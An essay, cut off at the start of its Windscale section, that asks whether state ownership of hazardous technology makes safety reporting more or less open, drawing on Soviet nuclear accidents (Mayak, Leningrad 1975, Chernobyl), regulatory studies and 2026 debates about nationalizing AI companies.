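# Does State Ownership of Hazardous Technology Make Safety Reporting More or Less Open?

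## What is being compared, and why ownership could cut either way

Governments and private companies have both run technology that can kill many people, and both have hidden accidents. The best-documented examples are nuclear power and nuclear weapons production. Some governments have built and run their own reactors, others license companies to do it, and the US government owns its nuclear weapons plants but pays companies to run them. Whether state ownership makes operators more or less open about safety problems became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed that the United States take over two of the leading AI developers if investors give up on them. They wrote that democratic oversight could make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive"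 to the public. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also wanted a takeover, while Adam Thierer made the opposing case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Schneier and Sanders count nuclear power among the successes of American public research, and it is also the field with the longest record of what state and private operators told people when something went wrong.

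### Owner, operator, regulator

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, warned that the word "nationalization" can "obscure as much as it clarifies", and this applies to reactors too. A government can own, run, or regulate a dangerous facility, and it can do any one of these without the others. Khanna (2026) drew the same distinction in *Who should own AI?*, arguing that the state does better as a referee than as the main player.

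State ownership means that a government owns the facility or program, whether government employees or a contractor's staff run it. The operator is the body that runs it day to day. An independent regulator is outside the operator's chain of command and has legal power to inspect, demand records and order changes. Under self-regulation, the body that owns or promotes a facility also sets and enforces its safety rules.

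| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Who enforces safety rules | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State operator policing itself | Government | Government body | The same body | Windscale, England, in 1957 |
| State operator under an independent regulator | Government | Government corporation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority |
| Private operator under an independent regulator | Company | Company | NRC | Most US power reactors |
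| Private contractor on a state site | Department of Energy (DOE) | Company under contract | DOE | US nuclear weapons plants |

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in the 1970s. The old arrangement largely survived at the weapons plants, which ended up with DOE. The department owns the sites, needs their output and enforces its own safety rules. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body, reviews DOE's work and advises on it, but it can't fine anyone or order a plant to close, so it isn't an independent regulator. Since 2025 DOE has also authorized some privately built test reactors without an NRC license, which puts private operators under a department that promotes the technology.

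The table matters because people often credit or blame ownership for the regulator's effects. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and an investor-owned utility answer to the same NRC inspectors, so a difference between them may well come from ownership. Windscale's managers and the Tennessee Valley Authority's managers both worked for governments, so a difference between them must have another cause, and the presence of an outside inspector is an obvious candidate.

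### Openness toward whom?

Transparency also needs to be broken down. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a forum of mostly wealthy governments, surveyed nuclear regulators in eighteen countries for *Commendable Practices on Transparency in Nuclear Regulatory Communication with the Public* (2011) and found no shared definition. In one country, the word meant almost total access to the regulator's documents. In another it meant explaining how the regulator reaches decisions, and in a third it meant the right to an answer to any question.

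All of those concern the public, which is usually the last to hear. Internal transparency means that safety information reaches other staff and other sites. Overseer transparency means that it reaches someone outside the operator whose job is to check. Public transparency means that everyone else can find out.

A program can do well on one kind of openness and badly on another. Imagine a secret weapons plant where engineers circulate every fault report and an inspector with a security clearance reads them all. The public learns nothing, but the people who could fix the faults know about them. Now imagine a company that posts a polished safety report online every year while its supervisors punish technicians for reporting problems. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* describes how workers at Millstone, a nuclear power station in Connecticut, suffered retaliation for whistleblowing,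 and how the agency responded in 1996 with a policy on employees' freedom to raise concerns.

What went wrong there is usually called a failure of safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that decide whether people in an organization raise, report and act on safety problems. The NRC's definition centers on a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", and its 2011 policy adds nine traits, including a questioning attitude, prompt correction of problems and an environment where staff can raise concerns without fear. The commission stresses that these traits matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost, and any operator, public or private, faces at least one of those pressures.

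A precursor is a smaller event that shows in advance how a disaster could happen. Suppose a relief valve sticks open at one reactor, the crew misreads the gauges, and somebody works out the problem after twenty minutes with no harm done. If the report reaches every plant with the same valve, those plants can retrain their crews. Otherwise, the next crew has to work out the problem alone, possibly in less time. Most precursors are dull, and an operator can hide one without outsiders noticing, so how it handles precursors is a better test of openness than how it handles a disaster.

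Classification legally restricts information to people who have a clearance and a need to know it. Much of the harm to internal transparency comes from the need-to-know requirement, since a cleared engineer at one plant may have no approved reason to read about a failure at another.

### Why a state owner might tell more, or less

The argument that state ownership promotes openness runs roughly like this:

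1. A government operator has no share price and no profit to protect. An accident report embarrasses its managers, but it doesn't frighten investors, so less money rides on silence.
2. It has no commercial rivals and so no trade secrets. Engineers can send the details of a fault to every site that uses the same equipment.
3. Legislators vote its budget. They can send auditors, demand files and question managers in public.
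4. Freedom-of-information law gives citizens a claim on its records. Every OECD country has had such a law since 2006, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, and private companies generally owe strangers nothing comparable.

Each of these can fail. A weapons plant has no profits, but a manager who stops the line to investigate a leak still misses production quotas. The plant also has to keep secrets from foreign enemies, even though it has no commercial rivals. The nuclear regulators in the OECD survey reported an ongoing conflict between openness and security, and American freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified records.

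State ownership could make safety reporting less open for several reasons. A government, unlike a company, can classify an accident, and an employee who then talks about it may be committing a crime. The inspector, if one exists, may work for the same government as the operator and share its aims. An accident in a national program also reflects on the nation, which gives ministers a reason to keep it quiet. The people it harms may be unable to sue. In the United States, they can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented, and the consent it gave in 1946 excludes harms caused by officials' policy choices. Without a lawsuit, their lawyers can't obtain internal memos through discovery.

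Political scientists have tested the part about inspectors. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked in 1977 whether a government can regulate itself, and doubted it. Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) developed that doubt into a theory. The theory holds that obeying the rules is harder for a public operator, because its managers must win political support for the money, while a firm can often pass the bill to customers. Breaking the rules is also less risky, because public agencies more often win their appeals to courts and legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for instance, lost a string of administrative and court fights over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption by legislation. Regulators, meanwhile, find it awkward to punish a public agency. A fine falls on the same taxpayers the regulator serves, closure is rarely a believable threat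 (the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy), and officials may see the agency's managers as fellow public servants.

They then checked federal records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on nearly 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20 percent more likely to be high-priority violators, but those that broke the rules were about 20 percent less likely to pay a fine. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations and 29 percent more monitoring violations than private ones. The monitoring figure is the most relevant to openness, because a monitoring violation means failing to take samples, report results on time or tell customers.

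These are relative differences, and the absolute ones are small, about one percentage point for air-pollution compliance in a given year. The gaps in formal enforcement against water utilities could be due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every kind of large facility, the ownership effect was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, and none of this involved state secrets, so the study supports the steps about money and sympathetic regulators but has no bearing on classification. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned against treating the result as a simple argument for privatization, which can itself reduce accountability.

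A later study of water pollution points partly the other way. In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson describe monthly data on 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. After a regulator took action against a government facility, its violations fell, but they found no significant effect on private facilities. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but regulators also took action against them more often, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to punish fellow officials. Earnhart and Jacobson also call the municipal plants much more diligent about reporting, although they write in the same summary that ownership makes no inherent difference to reporting compliance. Together, the two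 studies don't settle whether government ownership improves or worsens reporting, but they suggest that its effect is modest where plants have no secrets and outsiders check them.

Sources also disagree about whether a friendly regulator is a problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) draws on interviews with nearly fifty senior people at regulators and license holders in thirteen countries. They favored a cooperative relationship built on respect, openness and trust, in which the operator stays responsible for safety and the regulator oversees it on the public's behalf. That is plausible, since operators probably confide more in inspectors they trust. But the interviewees all belonged to one side or the other of that relationship. Konisky and Teodoro worry about what the regulator does after hearing bad news, and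 trust may make that response more lenient.

### Why a private owner might tell more, or less

Private owners face pressures that governments mostly escape. Injured people can sue them, and lawsuits can force them to make internal documents public. This pressure is weaker in nuclear power, because Congress has capped the industry's liability for accidents since 1957. A regulator can also credibly threaten a company's license, and the company can lose customers and market value if a violation is publicized.

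Companies that sell shares must describe their risks to buyers. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, it devoted about 90 of roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got around them. Few government programs have voluntarily disclosed anything similar. But securities law has a narrow purpose, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm the products could do to everyone else.

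Chakravorti also quotes Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason not to write down what it knows. Confidentiality agreements give employees a similar reason to keep quiet. A company can't jail them for talking, but the threat of being sued is enough to stop most people.

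The standard complaint about private owners is that cost pressure weakens safety, since safety work costs money now and saves money only if an accident would otherwise have happened. The best-known test of this in nuclear power is Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). After electricity markets were restructured, price-regulated utilities sold about half of all US commercial reactors to independent power producers. Hausman compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that kept their old arrangements, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved, because managers who sell power at market prices have their own reasons to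 avoid incidents. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several issues with the result in a replication study, and Hausman answered them in a *Comment* (2019).

This evidence concerns profit pressure. It compares one kind of commercial owner with another, so it can't settle anything about states. An owner with an interest in avoiding incidents may still have no interest in reporting them.

### Two traps in the evidence

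The number of incidents an operator reports equals the number that happened multiplied by the share that staff wrote down. Outsiders see only the reported number. Suppose one plant has 100 incidents in a year and reports 90, while another has 200 and reports 60. The second plant looks safer because it reports a third fewer incidents, even though it had twice as many. A high count may therefore reflect honest reporting, and a sudden drop may mean that a new manager has made staff afraid to report.

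Much of pollution law relies on operators' own reports. Because pollution can be diffuse and hard to detect or trace, many US statutes require facilities to monitor themselves, and several carry specific penalties for failing to keep records or falsifying them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*. A 2011 government audit found that states underreport drinking-water violations, but without systematic bias. Konisky and Teodoro argued that any bias would probably hide public agencies' violations, which would make the gap they found between public and private operators too small. For air pollution, they reran simplified versions of their models with a method that allows for undetected violations and got similar results. Reporting also complicates Earnhart and Jacobson's comparison of sewage plants, since a public plant that reports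 more diligently than its private neighbors may have a worse violation record partly for that reason.

Raw counts of reported incidents are therefore a poor guide to openness. Better evidence is how long news of an incident took to reach other sites, overseers and the public, and whether the operator or someone else disclosed it.

The comparison can also mislead because hidden accidents enter the record only when someone exposes them. Radioactivity from Chernobyl reached foreign detectors within days in 1986, but a fire contained on site would not be detected that way. Companies tend to be exposed by inspectors, litigants and their own whistleblowers, often within a few years, whereas the files of secret state programs become available when a government falls or when archives open decades later. A closely inspected company can therefore look worse than a state plant nobody inspects, and a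 recent classified program can appear to have hidden nothing because its files are still closed.

### Why these cases

No country has run identical reactors under identical regulators with two kinds of owner. The useful cases come close to this in some ways. Each involves a hazard that could kill many people, has a record that someone other than the operator has examined, and has a counterpart with a different kind of owner that is similar in most other ways.

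- The Soviet plants and Britain's Windscale reactors both belonged to states, served weapons programs and had no independent regulator in 1957. The political system differed.
- Japan had state-run and private reactor operators under the same national authorities.
- The Tennessee Valley Authority and America's private utilities run similar reactors under the NRC, which makes them the nearest thing to a direct test of ownership.
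- The US weapons plants combine a state owner, company operators and classification.
- DOE's pilot program for new reactors keeps private developers and replaces the NRC with a department that wants them to succeed.
- The US Navy's reactor program is state-owned, military and secret, like the weapons plants, but the Navy organized it very differently.

Most of the operators on the list are nuclear because states and companies have run nearly the same machines for decades, which is true of few other technologies this dangerous. These are also the operators whose troubles came to light, so the cases can show how openness fails under each kind of owner, but not how often either kind hides accidents.

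## Soviet nuclear plants, 1957 to 1986

The Soviet state owned every reactor, weapons plant and reactor design institute in the country, yet engineers there mostly did not share bad news, so state ownership alone is not enough to make them do so. But ownership was only one of the things that could have silenced them. The nuclear power program grew out of bomb-making, the government controlled the press, and until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectors worked for the ministry that made the weapons.

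### The waste tank at Mayak

On 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before Britain's Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The waste gave off heat as it decayed, so the tank needed constant cooling. The cooling system failed and nobody noticed, according to Thomas Rabl's account for the Environment & Society Portal. The waste reached about 350 degrees Celsius and burst through a 160-ton concrete lid.

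In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Brown writes that farmers in the villages downwind were bringing in a good harvest when soldiers in protective suits arrived the day after the explosion and told them to bury it. Whole families, including children, buried the crops with their bare hands. The authorities cleared the three most contaminated villages within ten days and four more by the end of 1958. They planned to clear others, but rebuilding villages was expensive, so they sent monitors to buy up and destroy the most radioactive produce. Rabl gives a larger total of more than 20 villages and over 11,000 people. Nobody gave the villagers an official reason, and the regional press speculated that the strange colors in the sky were polar lights.

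People inside the plant's closed city knew more, because they could see the fallout and hear the rumors. About 3,000 employees quit in the following months, and managers spent 11 million rubles persuading the rest that the city was safe. Soviet scientists set up a research station on the contaminated land and studied it for decades. People with clearances learned a good deal from the accident, but almost none of that information reached the people living on the fallout.

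Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, revealed the accident to Western readers in 1976. The Soviet government first admitted it in June 1989, nearly 32 years after the explosion, and said that 10,000 people had been evacuated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The accident was named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city itself did not appear on maps until 1989.

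### Why the CIA kept quiet

American intelligence knew of the explosion long before the American public did. Rabl writes that informants and spy photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960. Rabl says the agency kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the US government's plutonium site. The charge of concealment dates from 1977, when a citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, obtained CIA papers under the Freedom of Information Act and accused the agency of hiding the accident for nearly twenty years, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported.

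The most direct evidence of motive is *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret CIA memo to the agency's director. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo advised against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about reactor safety and waste storage, and the CIA could "get caught in the middle of this one." It also noted that nobody was pressing the agency to release anything.

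So the domestic nuclear debate did influence at least one decision to stay silent. The memo is weaker evidence for the larger accusation that the agency was protecting the nuclear industry. Its writers wanted to keep the agency out of a quarrel, which isn't quite the same thing, although silence would have helped the industry too. They were writing two decades after the explosion and a year after the CIA had released many of its raw reports, and they gave no reason for the earlier silence. They also didn't believe that a waste store had exploded on a massive scale, which they called "a scientifically incredible event". They referred to a reactor accident instead, which is hard to reconcile with Rabl's clear picture of 1960. An intelligence agency also has ordinary reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its informants. Protecting the industry is a plausible motive for the years before 1977,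 but the memo doesn't prove it.

A 1978 staff paper, reproduced in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2021), was written to answer a commissioner's question about what had happened in the Urals. Soviet hosts had told a visiting American team that they knew of no such incident and that their agencies handled only peaceful power plants. The NRC staff then asked the Department of Energy, which sent them, among other things, the CIA reports already made public through the information request. The Soviet hosts may have been honest, since the civil and military sides of the Soviet program also kept accidents from each other.

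### Two defects in one reactor

The Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine had four RBMK reactors. Planners had compared three designs for the site, and the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to get. These details come from an inquiry that Soviet regulators finished in 1991 under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency reprinted the inquiry's report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that wrote it.

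An RBMK is a stack of graphite seven meters high and nearly twelve across, with around 1,700 tubes running through it. Each tube holds uranium fuel with water boiling around it. The graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The water carries off the heat, but it also absorbs some of the neutrons, and that leads to the first defect:

1. The power rises a little, and more of the water turns to steam.
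2. Steam is much thinner than water, so it absorbs fewer neutrons.
3. The spare neutrons split more uranium, and the power rises again.

In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons to sustain the reaction, so losing water slows the reaction down. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and remains in place when the water turns to steam, so the reaction can speed up. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that the RBMK had a positive void coefficient.

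Losing water from the core raised an RBMK's reactivity, and the effect grew as the fuel aged and operators took out the extra neutron absorbers that came with a fresh load. Physicists measure reactivity in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge late from fission. Those late neutrons give people and machines time to control a reactor, and a sudden addition of more than one β lets the power multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that if a core lost its water, reactivity would rise by about two β and then fall, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations gave a rise of five β and no shutdown. Measurements at the first RBMK power station, near Leningrad, had suggested the same since the 1970s.

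The second defect was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when they drop into the core. A length of graphite hung under each absorbing section to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up, so that withdrawing the rod had a bigger effect. But when a rod was fully raised, the graphite didn't reach the bottom of the core, and 1.25 meters of water remained beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing section arrived to reduce it.

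This hardly mattered when plenty of rods were already partly inserted, but it was dangerous when operators had pulled almost all of them out. Steinberg's commission cited calculations that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, pressing the emergency button would add reactivity for the first eight seconds. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. The rules set a minimum equivalent to 15 rods, but operators thought its purpose was to help them keep the power even across a very large core. The computer that calculated how many rods' worth remained was about 50 meters from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes to produce the figure.

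On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. They had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of thermal power or more, but the power had collapsed, and they could raise it only to 200, with nearly all the control rods out. They started the test anyway. Thirty-six seconds later an operator ordered a shutdown, and within seconds the reactor exploded. The IAEA's advisers think that steam from the slowing pumps contributed and that inserting the control rods was probably decisive, but they are not certain exactly what started the power surge.

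### The warnings, 1975 to 1983

The Leningrad plant had come close to an accident like Chernobyl a decade earlier. On 30 November 1975 the crew of Unit 1 were taking a turbine out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down. After a shutdown, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and suppresses the reaction for a day or two. The crew were expected to meet a production plan and didn't want to wait. They pulled out almost all the control rods and forced the reactor back up, but only part of the core responded. That part overheated and a fuel channel burst. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), which relies mostly on participants' memoirs, reports that nearly a hundred fuel assemblies had to be removed and that radioactive material drifted over the region without residents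 being told. One engineer on the shift recalled that the crew broke the rules to save their bonuses.

Leningrad belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons program. The other RBMK stations, including Chernobyl, belonged to the Energy Ministry. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident itself and barred Energy Ministry officials from the inquiry and its files, though they were about to start up the same kind of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident but couldn't read the shift log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share it with Energy Ministry people.

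The official explanation for the Leningrad accident was a manufacturing fault in a tube. In private, the ministry's experts understood that the reactor was to blame, and in 1976 specialists at the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after the Chernobyl accident. The ministry did make other changes, including, according to Yusov and colleagues, the minimum of 15 rods. The other plants therefore received the new rule without the reason for it. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, told the Politburo in 1986 that he hadn't known why the limit existed or that anything similar had happened at Leningrad (*Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, 1986, the National Security Archive's translation of the secret working record).

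The KGB, the secret police, also collected safety information. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported in February 1979 that construction flaws at Chernobyl "might lead to failures and accidents," according to the Wilson Center's *Chernobyl*. The collection introduced in the University of Maryland's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident, 1986* includes a 1973 KGB report on bad concrete work at the site and a May 1983 report whose writer judged the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants extremely dangerous. The 1983 report was about design, but the other two were about construction, and fixing everything in them would have left both of the reactor's design defects in place. All three reports were secret, so control-room operators could not use them.

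In September 1982, a fuel channel burst at Chernobyl's Unit 1 during a trial run after repairs. The KGB in Kiev sent Moscow an urgent secret cable the next day, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop* (1982). News of an accident could evidently reach Moscow within a day through the security service. The KGB officers reported that the plant's rooms hadn't been seriously contaminated and that specialists were looking for the cause. The Energy Ministry's investigators never found it. The ministry removed the plant's chief engineer and reprimanded Bryukhanov.

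The control rod defect came to light in late 1983, when physicists started up the first RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania. They measured the same effect during the startup of Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. This time the chief design engineer's organization wrote to all the plants with RBMK reactors, saying that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely and promising design changes. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could raise the power in some conditions, and suspected that closer analysis would reveal other dangerous situations. But the designers didn't change the rods, and the plants didn't change their instructions. Many people thought the necessary conditions would never arise, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten."

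### Secrecy, or nobody checking

The physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson argued in *Chernobyl* (1992) that secrecy made the accident inevitable. Their reasoning is mostly persuasive. Engineers learn from accidents, and if every accident is secret, they can learn only from their own. Soviet society was split into compartments with little communication between them, so each plant had to discover the reactor's faults for itself. They cited testimony from Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the Chernobyl test, that he hadn't known about the earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

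Leningrad fits this argument well. The state owned both plants, yet one ministry kept the other from learning why a reactor had failed. Military secrecy is the obvious explanation, because the reactor came from the weapons ministry, which treated even an accident at a power station as an internal matter.

The rod defect fits this pattern much less well. The designers knew about it, the plants received a letter about it, and INSAG-7 lists regulators among those who received information about the reactor's problems and failed to understand what it meant. Nobody had both the job of calculating what would happen if an operator pressed the emergency button with nearly all the rods out and the power to close the plants until the designers had fixed the defect.

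Until 1984, the inspectors of Soviet nuclear plants belonged to a division of the weapons ministry. They approved Chernobyl's safety report in 1975, even though the design broke the national safety rules in several places and its designers hadn't listed the violations, although the rules required them to. The inspectorate remained weak after it separated from the ministry. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the Soviet prime minister, wanted to give its staff an absolute right of access to sites because, he said, "they are not allowed anywhere." Soviet computers were also badly out of date, and three-dimensional models that could simulate an RBMK properly became available only shortly before the accident.

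Shlyakhter and Wilson could reply, with some justification, that secrecy caused this too, since nobody outside the program could check the designers' work. Steinberg, in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, blamed the weapons ministry's arrogance on its complete immunity from outside oversight, criticism or competition. But openness didn't always help. In a Communist Party journal in 1979, Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, questioned the crowding of reactors near cities. Officials dismissed the warning and humiliated him in front of foreign reporters.

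Calling the accident inevitable therefore seems too strong. Steinberg's commission judged that the measures proposed after the 1983 discovery, which included redesigning the control rods and limiting how many could be fully withdrawn, might have prevented it. The designers could have carried out these measures without declassifying anything. Secrecy explains why Chernobyl's staff learned so little from Leningrad, but it doesn't explain well why a known fault stayed in the reactors for more than two years. The lack of analysis and of an independent regulator probably mattered more there.

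### What the Politburo heard and what Vienna heard

Soviet leaders were themselves badly informed about Chernobyl at first. The Energy Ministry initially told them that the fire was out, that crews were cooling the core and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The leaders ordered an evacuation once they understood more.

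On 3 July 1986, Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government's inquiry into the Chernobyl accident, told the Politburo that the operators' mistakes were the key cause and that flaws in the reactor had turned those mistakes into the worst accident in the industry's history. He said the steam effect, in which power rises as cooling water boils, was about twice as strong as the design had predicted, and that the control rods could strengthen it as they started into the core. Experts working for his commission had concluded that the RBMK would be "ostracized" if foreigners ever inspected it.

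Shcherbina also reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units in the five years to 1985, of which 381 were at RBMK stations and 104 at Chernobyl. These figures are hard to interpret. RBMKs account for about 37 percent of the total, and an official from the regulator told the same meeting that 40 percent of Soviet nuclear plants used that reactor, so they seem to have shut down about as often as the rest. An emergency shutdown can also mean that the protection system worked. Shcherbina's reply to a question about these events is more revealing. He said that ministries had discussed them one by one, but nobody had issued any overall conclusions.

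Ministries argued with each other at the Politburo session on Chernobyl, and the leaders talked openly about what to tell foreigners. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), taken by an aide to Mikhail Gorbachev, the energy minister pointed out that Westerners had already modeled the accident and asked whether the government should now "present lies to the IAEA." Gorbachev answered that nothing should stay secret unless it was specifically military. Yet the Politburo's public statement that month blamed the staff. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, ran the story under the headline *'Gross breaches' caused accident* (1986).

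The Vienna meeting on the Chernobyl accident took place from 25 to 29 August 1986. Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet nuclear scientist, headed the Soviet delegation. Its presentation was remarkably detailed by the standards of any earlier Soviet government, but it left out the design flaw in the control rods. INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, published its account in September as INSAG-1 and revised it six years later in INSAG-7.

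| Issue | Politburo, July 1986 | Vienna, August 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | Their mistakes were the key cause | An improbable series of rule violations caused the accident | They acted badly, but several supposed violations broke no rule |
| Steam effect | The main flaw in the reactor | Disclosed | A major cause |
| Control rods | Could increase power as they entered | Not disclosed | Probably decisive |
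| Running below 700 megawatts | A new rule now required shutdown | Soviet experts said the rules forbade it | No such rule existed before the accident |

The last row is the most awkward for the Soviet delegation. In July, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that the rule against running continuously below 700 megawatts was new. In the week after the August meeting, Soviet experts told INSAG that normal procedures forbade it, and INSAG-1 repeated this and said the operators had violated the rule. It isn't clear whether those experts were lying or confused.

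According to Shlyakhter and Wilson, the Soviet delegates arrived in Vienna with strict orders not to meet foreigners or answer their questions, and relaxed only because Legasov insisted. One delegate removed about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia, on instructions that Legasov said came from higher up. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled hearing Legasov tell the Soviet Academy of Sciences, back in Moscow, that he hadn't lied but "did not tell the whole truth." The government then classified the Vienna report at home, even though Americans could read it.

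The Soviet government emphasized operator error internally as well as to foreigners, but it withheld from foreigners the role of the control rods, which would have let them challenge that emphasis. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, emphasizes that the leaders knew by July 1986 that the design was at fault. Steinberg goes further and recalls the Politburo stressing the designers' errors, but in the transcript Shcherbina put the operators first. Steinberg says that the Kurchatov Institute considered 13 explanations in May and June 1986 and accepted only one, which combined the rods with the steam effect. The institute then prepared the report for Vienna, which left out the rods. Steinberg doesn't know who decided to omit them, and can only guess that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to do so.

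INSAG's members had almost no way to check what the Soviet delegates told them, because the delegates controlled the plant data and the operating rules. Without the rules, INSAG couldn't tell whether they had been sensible or whether the operators had broken them. Its members found the Soviet explanation plausible, made no attempt to develop alternatives, and published within weeks, warning that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. Blaming reckless operators and a peculiar foreign reactor also suited the Western nuclear industry, which wanted to tell a nervous public that such an accident couldn't happen at home.

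### How the account changed

Western analysts who tried to reproduce the Chernobyl explosion from the Vienna data often found that the steam effect alone was too weak, so they looked for another source of power, and some proposed the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, four years after the tests at Ignalina. Even then, Soviet officials continued to blame the staff.

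Steinberg's commission began work in February 1990 for the state nuclear regulator, which was no longer part of any ministry that built or ran reactors. The reactor's designers and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the plant's recorded data, but a Supreme Court official let the commission use the evidence from the criminal case instead. Specialists inside the weapons ministry also helped, and Steinberg credits them with most of the important research on the causes of the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet state still owned the reactors, but its regulator was now willing to contradict it. The regulator's independence was not the only reason, because Gorbachev's reforms had made it much safer to contradict officials by then.

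Steinberg, a former Chernobyl engineer, had obvious reasons to go easy on the plant's operators, so the commission's findings need some support from elsewhere. A report by a second group of Soviet experts, also reprinted in INSAG-7, provides it. Managers from the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute signed that report, and Steinberg says its conclusions don't differ in principle from the commission's.

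INSAG-7 still judged the crew's critical actions very badly, and most harshly criticized their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. But it withdrew or weakened most of the specific accusations in INSAG-1. The crew had permission to switch off the emergency cooling system, for example, and the turbine trip that INSAG-1 said would have saved the reactor would probably have destroyed it slightly earlier. INSAG-7 called it reprehensible that the rod defect had gone uncorrected for so long, and said that INSAG-1 would have been a different report if the Soviet delegation had revealed the defect.

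INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl, when most of its evidence was about the people in the control room. In 1992 it applied the term to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including designers, builders and regulators. According to INSAG, a good safety culture starts with national law, which must give the regulator enough independence and authority to resist pressure for production. That pressure was considerable at Chernobyl, where employees' pay depended on how much electricity the plant produced, as Shcherbina confirmed to Gorbachev.

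## Britain's Windscale fire of 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, resembled Mayak in many ways. The state owned it, it made plutonium for bombs, and no outside inspector had any power there. Its operator, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, was a public corporation that Parliament had created in 1954. The law required the Authority to keep its radiation from doing harm, but the Authority judged for itself whether it was succeeding. Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had opposition MPs and newspapers that the government didn't control, so the fire gives some idea of what democracy adds to openness when most other things are similar.

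### The pile and the fire

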